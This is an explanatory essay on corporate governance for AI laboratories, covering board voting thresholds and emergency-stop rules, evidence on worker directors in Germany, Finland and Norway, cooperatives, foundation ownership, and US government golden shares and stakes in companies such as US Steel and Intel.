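A simple majority makes it easiest to act, but it also lets an alliance of investors and workers control the board. A board with an even number of seats can also tie, and the simplest response is to let the motion fail. Giving the chair a casting vote, as German supervisory boards do, breaks the tie but favours whichever group supplies the chair.

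Supermajorities make it harder for one alliance to dominate, but they let a minority block a safety measure as easily as a reckless release. If nine votes were required, the four investor directors could block a new testing programme that everyone else wanted. Because a single vote can greatly change the balance, designers should test a threshold against every plausible alliance before putting it in a charter.

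Requiring a separate majority in each chamber protects each group even if all the others unite against it. But it also lets every group demand something in return for its consent. Worker directors, for example, might hold up a security measure until the company agreed to a pay rise. Such rules are also complicated. An early plan for GCERF, an international fund, required separate majorities from two groups whenever its board could not reach consensus. GCERF's *Governance Documents Part 1* (2015) records that its secretariat proposed a simple majority of the whole board instead, "for the sake of simplicity". The change meant that neither group could block a decision on its own.

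A veto limited to listed decisions is more precise. In the example, it doubles civil society's share of power on those decisions from 25 to 50 percent without adding a seat, which equals the combined share of investors and workers even if they vote together. The board can still decide everything else by simple majority. The list needs careful drafting, since executives could avoid a veto on new models by calling a new model an update. The veto also offers little protection if a simple majority can amend the list.

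### Applying the rules to four decisions

The most suitable rule depends on what happens if the board fails to agree. If the board deadlocks over releasing a model, the model stays unreleased, but a deadlock over an emergency stop leaves a dangerous model running. The following rules would suit the twelve-seat board.

| Decision | Votes needed | If nobody can agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Releasing a model** | Seven, including two of the three civil society directors | The model stays unreleased |
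| **Approving a budget** | Seven | The previous budget continues, with a set increase |
| **Dismissing the chief executive** | Seven, with no group veto | The chief executive stays until a fixed term ends |
| **Stopping a deployment in an emergency** | Either of two named people | The stop takes effect at once and lasts 72 hours |

A release may be impossible to reverse, particularly if the company lets people download the model, so a deadlock should prevent it. Civil society directors should have the veto because investors and employees with stock stand to gain from a release. Requiring consent from two of the three civil society directors stops one stubborn or absent director from deciding the matter alone. These directors should judge the model against a written risk limit. The veto should cover only new models and major increases in ability, so that the company doesn't need their consent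 for every minor repair.

A veto over the budget differs from other vetoes because the company cannot operate without a budget. If every group had this veto, each could threaten to leave staff unpaid. Letting the previous budget continue would keep staff paid, but directors could still use a veto to limit growth. Suppose a laboratory spent $10 billion on computing last year and plans to spend $25 billion this year. If six directors block the new budget, the laboratory has 60 percent less for computing than it planned, which may be what they want. An automatic increase, agreed in advance, would reduce their leverage. The charter could also require the consent of two civil society directors for any cut to safety testing.

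Strict voting rules can protect a poor chief executive. The Global Fund's board can replace its executive director, but four members of either group can block the motion even if the other 16 support it. The four-year term limits the damage, because the board must eventually make a new appointment. An AI company should let a simple majority dismiss its chief executive, because the chief executive controls much of the information directors need. Investors and workers could use this rule to remove a cautious chief executive, so appointing a permanent successor should require eight votes.

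A board's decision to remove a chief executive will not last if the company cannot function afterwards. OpenAI's board had the votes to fire Sam Altman in 2023 but had to take him back. Before they vote, directors should therefore agree on an interim replacement and on what they will tell staff and major suppliers.

Ordinary board procedures are too slow for an emergency. FSC, for example, requires 15 days' notice of a board meeting. The Global Fund lets its chair and vice-chair make urgent decisions between meetings, but they must immediately tell the board why the matter could not wait. If the two disagree, the chair decides. The posts alternate between donors and implementers every three years.

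That last rule would be dangerous if it governed stopping an AI model, because a chair who opposed a stop would always prevail. It would be safer to let either of two people order a stop, perhaps the head of security and a civil society director. Suppose each has a 90 percent chance of recognising an emergency and a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmless event for one. If their errors are independent, they will stop the model in 99 percent of emergencies but also in about 10 percent of harmless events. Requiring both to agree would nearly eliminate false alarms, but they would stop the model in only 81 percent of emergencies.

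A time limit would reduce the harm from false alarms. The board would have 72 hours to meet, and the stop would then end unless seven directors or two of the three civil society directors extended it. Without that second option, the majority that approved the release could wait for the stop to expire, and civil society's veto would be useless against dangers that emerged after release.

Stopping a model can also hurt people. If hospitals rely on one to summarise medical notes, their doctors need an alternative within minutes of a shutdown. The two people with emergency powers should therefore be able to disable a single function or restore an earlier version, and the company should rehearse both procedures with the hospitals.

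## Giving workers seats on the board

Workers have sat on company boards for longer than any other group that might share control with investors. Many European countries give workers a legal right to elect directors, an arrangement called codetermination. Economists have measured its effects by comparing companies covered by these laws with similar companies that are not covered.

### How codetermination works in Germany

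Large German companies have two boards. The executive board runs the business from day to day. The supervisory board appoints the executives, sets their pay, monitors them and can dismiss them. It also takes part in major decisions, and many charters require its approval for investments above a set amount. Workers elect members of the supervisory board only, so their representatives help choose the executives but do not manage the company.

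In Germany, the number of board seats workers get depends mainly on the company's size, under three laws that Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) describe in *Labor in the Boardroom*.

| Company | Workers' share of the seats | If the two sides tie |
|---|---|---|
| **Up to 500 employees** | None, except in most stock corporations founded before August 1994, where it is one-third | Does not arise if each side votes together |
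| **501 to 2,000 employees** | One-third | Does not arise if each side votes together |
| **More than 2,000 employees** | Half | The chair, normally a shareholder representative, has a casting vote |
| **Coal and steel, more than 1,000 employees** | Half | Shareholders have no casting vote |

Outside coal and steel, half the seats give workers less than half the power. On a board of twenty, ten worker directors can force a tie, but the chair then casts a second vote and the shareholders win 11 to 10. One of the workers' seats must also go to a senior manager (Gorton and Schmid 2000, *Class Struggle inside the Firm*), who may side with the shareholders. If each side votes as a bloc, workers have no power as measured by the Banzhaf index, whether they hold a third of the seats or half.

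Worker directors have more influence when the shareholders' directors disagree. On a board of twelve, four worker directors need three allies to pass a motion. Supervisory boards also tend to decide unanimously, so shareholders may make concessions that the votes don't show.

The workforce elects its directors by secret ballot. All or most of them must be employees, although unions can nominate outsiders at larger companies. Worker directors have the same rights as other directors and the same duty to the company.

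German workers may also elect a works council, which is separate from the board, at any workplace with at least five employees. The council shares decisions with management on working hours, leave, monitoring and dismissal procedures. About 40 percent of German workers have one, according to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026). Board seats, by contrast, give workers a vote on who runs the company and where it invests. The same people often serve on both the council and the board. Neither body usually sets basic pay, which unions negotiate for whole industries.

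### What happened when Germany dropped the rule for new companies

Until 1994, German stock corporations of any size had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. A last-minute political compromise ended this rule for small companies founded on or after 10 August 1994 but kept it for older ones, which could not avoid it by reincorporating as a new stock corporation. A small company's founding date therefore determined, almost by accident, whether it had worker directors.

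Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared 229 stock corporations founded within two years of that date, using wage data from social security records. They also checked the results against 12,639 limited liability companies of the same ages, whose rules had not changed. Their estimates of the effect on a company's pay, after allowing for differences between its workers, ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 percent. None was clearly different from zero, and the main comparisons ruled out a gain of more than about 4 percent. Pay gaps within companies did not change either.

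The study also tested a well-known objection to worker directors, which economists call the *hold-up problem*. In the study's model, a worker's wage is

$$w = b + \varphi \cdot \frac{Y - bL - c'K}{L}$$

Here $b$ is what the worker could earn elsewhere, $Y$ is the company's output, $L$ is its number of workers, and $c'K$ is the resale value of its equipment. The fraction is the surplus per worker, and $\varphi$ is the share of it that workers can bargain for.

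Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted in 1979 that codetermination would make workers poorer because companies would struggle to raise capital. For example, suppose a machine costs $100, produces $120 of output and has a resale value of $40. Once the company has bought it, workers and owners can bargain over the $80 difference between its output and its resale value. If workers can claim 30 percent of that, they receive $24 and the owners keep $96, which is less than the machine cost. Owners who foresee this will not buy the machine.

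German companies with worker directors had, on the central estimates, over 50 percent more fixed assets per worker than those without. That figure is too imprecise to show that worker directors greatly increase investment, but it makes a large fall unlikely. A fall would be expected if owners held back investment for fear that workers with seats would capture more of the returns, which is known as the hold-up problem. But workers captured about the same share of any extra output whether or not they had seats, so owners had little to fear.

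Most of these companies were small, and fewer than 7 percent of those founded after the reform reached 500 employees. The sample also left out scientific research and education, because German law exempts organisations that mainly pursue such aims. A nonprofit AI laboratory might qualify for the same exemption.

### Finland and Norway

Finland's law gives workers weaker formal powers but may have helped them more. Since 1991, companies with at least 150 employees have had to negotiate some form of representation if their workers want it. If negotiations fail, workers can claim 20 percent of the seats on either a board or a management group, whichever the company chooses. Even then, their representatives have no part in choosing managers or setting their pay.

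Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, compared companies above the threshold in 1988 with those below it, before and after the law. Output per worker rose by about 7 percent more in the companies above it. The share of workers who left each year for unemployment or other non-employment fell by about two percentage points, or 14 percent. Wages rose by perhaps 2 percent, profit margins did not change, and workers were no less likely to leave for another job.

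These representatives had little voting power. They most often sat on management groups, where fewer than 2 percent of companies let them vote. Harju and colleagues attribute the gains to better communication. Managers can show representatives the accounts to persuade them that a crisis is real, and representatives can suggest ways to save money without layoffs. The law took effect as Finnish unemployment rose from 3.5 to about 16.5 percent, so its effect on layoffs may be smaller in ordinary times.

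Simple comparisons between Norwegian companies with and without worker directors can easily mislead. Workers in Norway can demand one director at a company with 30 employees and at least two at a company with 50. Norwegian companies, unlike German ones, usually have a single board, which hires the chief executive and is closer to daily business. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) used records of about 1.5 million workers from 2004 to 2014. People who moved to a company with worker directors gained 4.3 percent in pay compared with colleagues who moved elsewhere, while those who moved in the opposite direction lost 3.4 percent. When a company's value added fell by 10 percent, workers' pay fell by 0.2 percent if the company had worker directors and by 0.9 percent if it did not.

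But worker directors did not cause these advantages. The share of companies with worker directors jumps just above 30 employees, with no matching jump in wages. Pay also changed little at 789 companies after they first adopted worker directors. Companies with worker directors tend to be larger and more unionised, and the advantages disappeared once Blandhol and colleagues accounted for this. They conclude that workers would not gain from a law requiring board seats.

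Jäger and Schoefer describe two more recent studies with similar results. Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke's *A Seat at the Table* (2025) examined France after the country required worker directors at companies with over 1,000 employees. The other study compared ten reforms across 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019 and found no significant effect on wage growth, productivity growth or workers' share of national income. Its national estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects.

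### Lower share prices with half the seats

Using data on German stock corporations in the 1990s, Gorton and Schmid estimated that shareholders valued companies 26 percent lower when workers had half the board seats instead of a third. They argue that employees directed some of the companies' surplus to themselves and may also have steered the companies towards goals other than shareholder value.

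A discount that large would matter to a laboratory that needs outside money. To raise $10 billion, a company must sell 10 percent of its shares at a valuation of $100 billion, but 13.5 percent at a valuation of $74 billion.

There are good reasons to doubt the figure, however. The companies with equal representation were also larger, so the result depends on how well Gorton and Schmid separated the effect of the seats from the effect of size. If passing 2,000 employees cost shareholders a quarter of their investment, many companies would stop hiring just before that number, but later researchers found no cluster of companies there. Blandhol and colleagues also note that Gorton and Schmid found no significant effect on average wages, so higher pay is unlikely to explain the discount, though resistance to layoffs and restructuring might.

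Other research on company value is mixed. *Sustainable corporate boards with employee representation* cites a 2006 study by Fauver and Fuerst, which found that moderate representation can increase a German company's value. Managers also viewed one-third representation more favorably than equal representation. In survey results that Thomas Paster reported in 2012, 57 percent of German companies where workers had one-third of the seats considered this an advantage and 19 percent a disadvantage. Where workers had half the seats, 34 percent saw an advantage and 38 percent a disadvantage.

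### Why the measured effects are small

The most convincing explanation is that worker directors have too few votes. In Harju and colleagues' survey of 111 Finnish representatives, fewer than 5 percent thought they could influence strategic decisions, and fewer than 20 percent thought they could influence wages. The same explanation would account for managers' greater dislike of equal representation. The coal and steel law of 1951, which gave shareholders no casting vote, also provides some evidence. Jan Svejnar found that wages then rose in steel, though not in coal mining. But he used averages for whole industries, and something else may have raised steelworkers' pay.

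European managers may also already consult their workers, leaving a formal seat with little to add. Surveys show a good deal of informal consultation at companies without worker representatives. But results were similar in France, where labour relations are much more hostile than in Germany or Finland. Strong unions do not fully explain the German result either, because worker directors had no detectable effect on wages even in industries where fewer companies followed union agreements. Works councils do not seem to have made board seats redundant, since the estimated wage effects were, if anything, larger where works councils were more common.

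Companies also avoid the law. *Germany: decline of codetermination continues* reports that Sebastian Sick, a German researcher, studied how they do this using data from the end of 2022. Gorton and Schmid suggest that codetermination is one reason German owners often prefer partnerships to corporations. Avoidance reduces the number of workers represented by directors, but it cannot explain why worker directors had so little effect at the companies that had them. The older companies in the 1994 study could not easily escape the rule, and the 789 Norwegian companies had adopted worker directors.

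Some German companies keep their worker directors but move important business to committees that shareholders control. This subtler kind of avoidance may matter more than avoiding worker directors altogether. An AI company that wants worker directors to have real influence should therefore guarantee them places on the committees that handle safety, pay and nominations.

### How AI laboratories differ

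These studies measured wages, jobs, investment and profits. None tested whether worker directors make a company less likely to harm outsiders, which is the main reason for sharing control of an AI laboratory. The Finnish result is somewhat encouraging, because engineers who know about a fault could warn the board. But a warning only helps if the board acts on it, and worker directors in Europe rarely change company strategy.

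Workers for an AI laboratory also differ greatly in how much they need a board seat. Suppose a researcher contributes $1 million a year after other costs and could earn $950,000 at a rival. In the wage formula above, raising $\varphi$ from 10 to 30 percent increases the researcher's pay from $955,000 to $965,000, or about 1 percent. For a data labeller whose work is worth $20 an hour to the laboratory and who could earn $4 elsewhere, the same change raises pay from $5.60 to $8.80, or 57 percent.

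*Workers as Partners* (2024), a theoretical paper, similarly finds that the case for strong bargaining power is strongest where workers' alternatives are poor compared with what they produce. That describes many labellers better than it describes researchers. But the example assumes that a board seat would increase $\varphi$, and in Germany board seats did not do so. Labellers who work for contractors have a further problem, because the laboratory's board does not set their wages. The board could, however, refuse to hire contractors that pay below a minimum rate.

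Researchers already have power because they can leave, as OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023. A board seat would let them object before a dispute became a crisis. They could also raise concerns without threatening to quit, which matters to employees whose visas or families make leaving difficult.

For safety, the most important difference between German workers and AI laboratory employees is share ownership. German worker directors generally represent people with no claim on profits, who may lose their jobs after an accident but would not get rich from a successful launch. Many laboratory employees own stock, so a director who wanted to win the next staff election would have good reason to oppose a delay that might cut the share price. *Sustainable corporate boards with employee representation* also cites French research from 2011, which found that directors representing employee shareholders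 increased company value. That benefits investors, but it suggests that such directors may be poor at restraining them.

### Who counts as a worker

Whoever decides which workers can vote for the worker directors largely decides whose interests those directors will serve. A hypothetical laboratory might have 3,000 employees, of whom 2,700 own stock, and 12,000 labellers who work for contractors and own none.

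| Who can vote | Voters | Own stock | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employees only** | 3,000 | 90% | Employees with stock |
| **Employees and labellers** | 15,000 | 18% | Labellers, with 80% of the votes |
| **Employees without stock** | 300 | 0% | Probably new and junior staff |
| **Employees without stock, and labellers** | 12,300 | 0% | Labellers, with 98% of the votes |

Letting only employees vote for the worker seats is the easiest option to run and follows the usual European practice. It brings in people who understand the models, but most of them would profit from a model's release. It also excludes the data labellers.

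Letting labellers vote in the same election solves that problem, but they could then fill every worker seat, leaving safety engineers with no more say than before. Labellers might reasonably care more about pay and exposure to distressing material than about dangerous models.

Restricting the vote to staff without stock removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the 300 people left may know little about the laboratory's most sensitive work. Management could also disqualify its critics by giving each of them one share. A limit on the value of holdings, such as excluding anyone whose stock and options are worth more than a year's salary, would be harder to abuse than a complete ban. At a successful laboratory, that limit might still exclude nearly all the senior researchers.

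Separate seats would work better than any single electorate. Employees could elect one director and labellers another, so neither group could outvote the other. Employees with stock could vote in the staff election, but candidates would have to sell their shares or give up any gains above a fixed amount while in office. German unions apply a similar principle to directors' fees. IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, requires members who receive more than €5,000 a year as ordinary supervisory board members to give 90 percent of the excess to a union-affiliated foundation. A director with a fee of €100,000 must give up at least €85,500. This makes the job less attractive to people who want it for the money, and worker directors still have their salaries.

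The labellers' election would need more preparation. Contractors hold the labellers' names, so the laboratory would have to require them to give a list to an independent election organiser. A minimum of perhaps 100 hours on the laboratory's projects in the past six months would keep out people who signed up only to vote. Labellers would also need protection from contractors that stopped offering work to candidates they considered troublesome. One solution is to let unions nominate outsiders, as Germany does, because a union official does not depend on the contractor for a living.

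A board seat would not address most of workers' everyday complaints. In Germany, works councils deal with working hours, monitoring and dismissals, and data labellers employed by a contractor may gain more from a similar council at that contractor. The laboratory could make such a council a condition of the contract and agree to negotiate with it over deadlines and exposure to disturbing material, since the laboratory's orders largely determine both.

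### Proposals for worker directors

Most proposals to require worker directors in the United States and Britain would cover large companies in general, including large technology companies. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining describe two US Senate bills. The Reward Work Act would let workers at larger corporations elect a third of the directors, and the Accountable Capitalism Act, which Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed in 2018, would let them elect 40 percent. In Britain, the Labour Party proposed in 2018 that workers elect a third of the board at companies with more than 250 employees.

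All three proposals would leave shareholders with a majority. If the European results carry over, the proposals would have small effects on wages and strategy. Jäger and Schoefer warn against assuming this, because American workers have much less support outside the boardroom. Union agreements cover about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States, compared with about 52 percent of German workers. A board seat might help American workers more because they have little other support, or less because there is no union to train and advise the director.

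Employee numbers are also a poor guide to which AI companies matter. A laboratory can be worth billions of dollars and train a dangerous model with fewer than 250 employees, particularly if contractors do much of its work. A law aimed at AI would work better if it based its threshold on computing expenditure, or counted contractors' staff according to the hours they work for the laboratory.

A laboratory can give its workers a say on the board without a new law by issuing them special shares that elect and remove a director. Anthropic's employee shares, however, only settle disputes over one seat. A staff-elected director would still need allies to stop a release. The charter could help by letting that director and one civil society director together delay a release for 30 days while outside experts examine the staff's concerns.

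## Placing ownership with cooperatives, foundations or governments

When workers or the public choose a director, that director usually joins a board that shareholders still dominate. If a cooperative, foundation or government owns the voting shares, it elects the board and can refuse to sell the company. But investors pay less for shares without votes, so the company may find it harder to raise money.

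### One member, one vote

A cooperative belongs to the people who work for it, buy from it or sell to it. Each member has one vote, however much money they have invested. Members elect the board, and they generally share any profit they don't reinvest according to how much they worked or traded, not how much they invested.

Ordinary employee shares give people votes in proportion to how many they hold, whereas a worker cooperative gives each member one vote. The biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks gave its employees shares with ten votes each when it listed in 2021, according to the Collective Intelligence Project. An executive with a million of those shares would have a thousand times the votes of a technician with a thousand.

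Visa began as a cooperative of the banks that used its payment network. Its founder, Dee Hock, thought the system would fail if a single institution owned it, and persuaded Bank of America to spin off its card business. Rival hospitals might likewise share records to train a model they owned together, but not one that belonged to a competitor. Visa later moved to investor ownership, but the Associated Press, which American newspapers founded in the nineteenth century, is still a cooperative.

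Most cooperatives have one kind of member, but a French law of 2001 created a form with several, the *société coopérative d'intérêt collectif* (SCIC). An SCIC must have at least three categories of members, including its workers and the people who use its products. The third can be volunteers, local authorities or funders. Members normally vote as individuals, but an SCIC can group them into voting colleges, each with between 10 and 50 percent of the votes. A funder who provided 80 percent of the capital could therefore never have more than half the votes. The SCIC also may not set the colleges' percentages according to who supplied the capital.

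The hospitals' developer could use this form to give hospitals 50 percent of the votes, its staff 30 percent and patients' associations 20 percent. The hospitals would then need at least one vote from another college to pass anything.

An SCIC must also put at least 57.5 percent of its annual surplus into reserves that members can never divide among themselves. Members could receive at most €4.25 million of a €10 million surplus. This protects the cooperative's future but gives outside investors little reason to take a large risk. Railcoop, an SCIC founded in 2019 to run passenger trains between Bordeaux and Lyon, attracted more than 10,000 members but could not raise enough money to start the service. A court ordered its liquidation in 2024. Like a railway, an AI laboratory has to buy expensive equipment before it can earn anything.

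Britain has a type of company with no shares, the company limited by guarantee. Its members promise to pay a small sum if the company fails, and they elect the directors. In an article for Warwick Business School, Adrian Tate and Christian Stadler recommend this structure for AI companies, citing the health insurer Bupa as proof that it can work commercially. Tate runs a software business with this structure. He and Stadler concede that impartial members are hard to find. If the board decides who may become a member, the directors effectively choose the people who elect them.

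### Mondragon and its workers without votes

The best evidence that cooperatives can grow large is Mondragon, a group of about 80 worker cooperatives that began in Spain's Basque Country in 1956. It employs roughly 70,000 people in manufacturing, retail, finance and education. Each cooperative's members elect a governing council, which appoints the managers. A new member pays in about €16,000, often through deductions from wages.

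Eroski, the group's supermarket chain, divides the seats on its governing council equally between workers and consumers. This shows that a large business can share control between two groups with opposing interests in prices and wages, although a supermarket's products are easier for consumer representatives to judge than an AI model.

Each member of Mondragon has one vote, but many people who work for the group are not members and have no vote. The group expanded abroad by setting up or buying ordinary companies, whose staff are not members. Some workers in Spain also have temporary contracts without membership. An AI cooperative, whose existing members would decide who could join, could easily repeat this pattern if its engineers were members and its data labellers worked for a contractor.

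Fagor Electrodomésticos, the group's maker of household appliances, is an example of such a business failing. It bought the French manufacturer Brandt in 2005, shortly before demand collapsed in the financial crisis. By 2013 it owed more than €800 million and had about 5,600 workers, most of them outside the Basque Country. The other cooperatives, which had already put money in, refused to provide more, and Fagor went bankrupt. Mondragon found most of the members jobs in other cooperatives or early retirement, a right the subsidiaries' employees did not have. Members still lost the capital they had paid in, and some lost savings they had lent to the company.

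Fagor was not typical. In *Are Worker-Managed Firms More Likely to Fail than Conventional Enterprises?*, Burdín (2014) followed firms in Uruguay and found that worker-managed ones were 29 percent less likely to close in any given period, after allowing for other differences. In *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms*, Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006) found that Italian cooperatives paid about 14 percent less than conventional firms and that their pay varied more, but their employment was steadier. Members seem to accept lower wages in bad years to protect jobs, which is harder at a laboratory whose researchers can get a better offer elsewhere.

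Neither study covers a business that needs billions of dollars before it has a product. If each of Mondragon's 70,000 workers paid €16,000, they would raise about €1.1 billion. A laboratory with 3,000 employees that had to raise $10 billion from them would need more than $3 million from each. Cooperatives suit smaller developers, or groups of established organisations that can pay for a model together.

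### How a foundation controls a listed company

A foundation has assets and a purpose but no owners. It can control a company while other people supply most of the capital, if its shares carry enough votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk this way. Through a holding company, it has about 28 percent of the shares but 77 percent of the votes, because the shares it keeps carry ten times as many votes as the publicly traded shares.

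Other foundations control companies through a majority of votes or a special share. The trust that controls Hershey, the American chocolate company, has about 80 percent of the votes and appoints every director, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation has a 26 percent stake in OpenAI and elects its directors through a special share. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares' votes can remove up to a third of the board in any 12-month period, but investors gain little from removing directors because the Foundation chooses the replacements.

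A charitable foundation holds about 94 percent of the equity in the German engineering group Bosch and spends its dividends on good causes, but it has no control rights. A separate trust holds 93 percent of the votes. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, is responsible for both charitable spending and control of the business.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's objectives are to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, support medical research, support diabetes hospitals in Denmark, and fund scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Fried and Reiter point out that most of these objectives require the company to keep paying dividends, so the foundation wants much the same thing as other shareholders.

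A foundation with these aims can still intervene forcefully. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs and its share price fell sharply, the foundation demanded a larger change of directors than the board would accept. The chair and six other independent directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over. The dispute was about how to restore the company's growth, which investors also wanted. The other shareholders could not have blocked the change even if they had all voted against it.

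Danish law also lets Novo Nordisk's employees elect half as many directors as the shareholders do, which gives them a third of the board's seats. But the foundation can still outvote them, and its power does not come from patients, doctors or the public.

Foundation directors are guardians unless outside groups can appoint and replace them. A foundation that holds a company's voting shares could give outside groups this power without changing the shares. For example, if it had nine directors, hospitals, workers and a public panel could each appoint and replace three.

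### Survival and returns under foundation ownership

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with companies under other kinds of ownership. The foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. Their ownership also changed less, as one would expect when the owner has no heirs and is often not allowed to sell.

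Investors in foundation-owned companies also seem to earn respectable returns, as Hansmann's account of northern Europe suggested. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than other listed companies.

There is some evidence from the United States that control by a charitable trust can reduce a company's value to shareholders. When Hershey's trustees announced in 2002 that they might sell the company, its share price rose by about a quarter. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale for the sake of the local community, and the trustees abandoned it. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimate that blocking the sale destroyed $2.7 billion of shareholder value. Some of that was the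 premium a buyer would have paid for control, but investors evidently thought someone else could run Hershey more profitably. The estimate covers only shareholders, and the town's residents might have judged the outcome differently.

Longer survival and good returns don't prove that foundation ownership causes success, because founders usually donate a company late in life, after it has prospered for decades. In a hypothetical case, strong companies have a 50 percent chance of lasting another 40 years and weak ones have a 10 percent chance. If founders donate only strong companies, about half of the foundation-owned companies will survive, compared with a smaller share of the rest, even if the change of owner makes no difference.

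Studies can compare companies of similar size and age, but they cannot easily measure what a founder privately knows about the company's prospects. Comparisons of survival rates also favour foundations almost by definition if researchers count a takeover as the end of a company. A foundation that refuses every bid keeps its company among the survivors, even where a merger would have served customers better.

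In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) found that Danish companies owned by foundations performed better if the foundation kept more distance from the company's management. Their measure of distance includes whether the same people sit on both boards. Selection could also affect this result, but it is a further reason to worry about the overlap between the boards of OpenAI's Foundation and its company.

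### When the mission conflicts with profit

The Danish evidence is also limited for AI because a foundation that funds diabetes research benefits whenever its drug company makes more money, while an AI foundation may have to stop its company from selling a profitable model. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that raised money from investors and also gave self-appointed guardians a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Patagonia and the software company Mozilla avoid the conflict because they have no outside investors.

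When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it kept control of finance and operations but agreed to leave the brand's "social mission" to a board whose independent directors chose their successors. The two sides settled their differences privately for about 20 years. In July 2021, the independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The decision harmed investors, as several American states sold their Unilever securities and the group lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the right to sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

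Fried and Reiter put OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman in the same category, because it endangered investors and safety-minded researchers then left. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. Two cases are thin support for that prediction, and Fried discloses having been an expert witness in a related arbitration. Their account is still a useful warning to designers. Unilever could defeat the directors because it held the operational rights that the licensee needed. A body that can veto a model's release also needs control of whatever else the release requires, such as the model's files and the licences to use them.

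### Four ways for a government to hold power

A government can have a good deal of control over a company with little money invested, or a large investment with little control.

| Form | Control rights | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|
| **Full ownership** | Elects the whole board | All profits and losses |
| **Board seat** | One director's vote and access to information | None required |
| **Passive stake** | Few or none, by agreement | A share of profits and of any rise in value |
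| **Golden share** | A veto over listed decisions | Little or none |

Full ownership gives a government the most power over a laboratory, but taxpayers must pay for everything, and the government also writes the rules for the laboratory's competitors. A majority stake can also be costly. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reports that the United States put nearly $50 billion into the carmaker General Motors during the 2008 financial crisis, took about 60 percent of it, and lost roughly $10 billion. The purpose was to save the company, so the loss alone does not make the rescue a failure.

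The US government acquired stakes in 41 companies between the start of Donald Trump's second term and December 2026, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Two of the early deals used nearly opposite methods.

### The golden share in US Steel

Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025. To get the US government's approval, it agreed to issue a golden share. Fortune (2025) reports that US Steel now needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, transfer production or jobs abroad, or close factories. The share also carries the right to appoint one director, whom S&P Global describes as independent.

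Three months later the government threatened to use its golden share. US Steel had told 800 workers in Granite City, Illinois, that their plant would stop operating in November, though it planned to keep paying them. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the chief executive and said that Trump would invoke the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days, according to Paoli (2025) in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*, so the government didn't have to formally cast its veto.

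The workers benefited but had no control over the outcome. Their union, which had opposed the takeover because it feared closures, cannot invoke the golden share itself. The plant could close if a future government cared less about Granite City.

The charter also requires US Steel to get "the written consent of Donald J. Trump" or his designee while Trump is president, according to Spotlight PA (2025). Under any other president, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. This contradicts the White House's statement that the share belonged to whoever was president.

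In November 2025 Trump gave the consent powers to a senior Commerce Department official and appointed a lawyer from the same department as the director. Both keep these roles while they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). The director may be independent of US Steel and Nippon, but he is not independent of the president, who can replace him.

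Such a golden share would be more dangerous at an AI company, because a president with a veto over products could demand changes to how a model answers political questions before agreeing to its release. The company might comply without any public order, as US Steel did after a telephone call. An AI golden share should therefore cover a short list of safety decisions and exclude the content of a model's political answers. An independent body whose members serve fixed terms should hold the share, and the company should have to publish every request it receives, including informal ones. A panel that citizens help choose, as in the earlier proposal for a golden share held in trust, would further reduce the president's influence over the veto.

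### Intel's passive shareholder

In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel agreed to issue the US government up to 433.3 million shares, about 10 percent of the company, in return for $8.9 billion. Intel had expected to receive most of this money as grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip production. The government got no board seat and no special right to information.

The government also promised to vote as Intel's board recommends, with exceptions (Intel's *Form 8-K*, 2025). This passive stake makes the existing directors harder to remove. If everyone votes and the government's 10 percent always supports the board, opponents need 50 of the remaining 90 percent, or about 56 percent of the other shareholders' votes. The exceptions are also broad, since the government may vote freely on anything that would seriously harm its relationship with Intel.

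Another term gives the government influence without a vote. If Intel's stake in its foundry business, which manufactures chips, falls below 51 percent, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At a market price of $100, that right would be worth about $19 billion, largely at other shareholders' expense. Intel can still sell the foundry, but it has a strong financial reason not to. An AI company could use the same method to discourage the sale of its most capable model.

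Intel warned its shareholders that the U.S. government's interests might differ from theirs and that foreign regulators might treat the company differently. Intel earned 76 percent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States. An American AI company would have a similar problem if foreign governments hesitated to put sensitive data into a model partly owned by the U.S. government.

### Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

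Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 percent by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). That month OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5 percent of the company to share the profits from AI with the public. The Next Web (2026) calculates that the stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. OpenAI wanted other laboratories to contribute too, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would.

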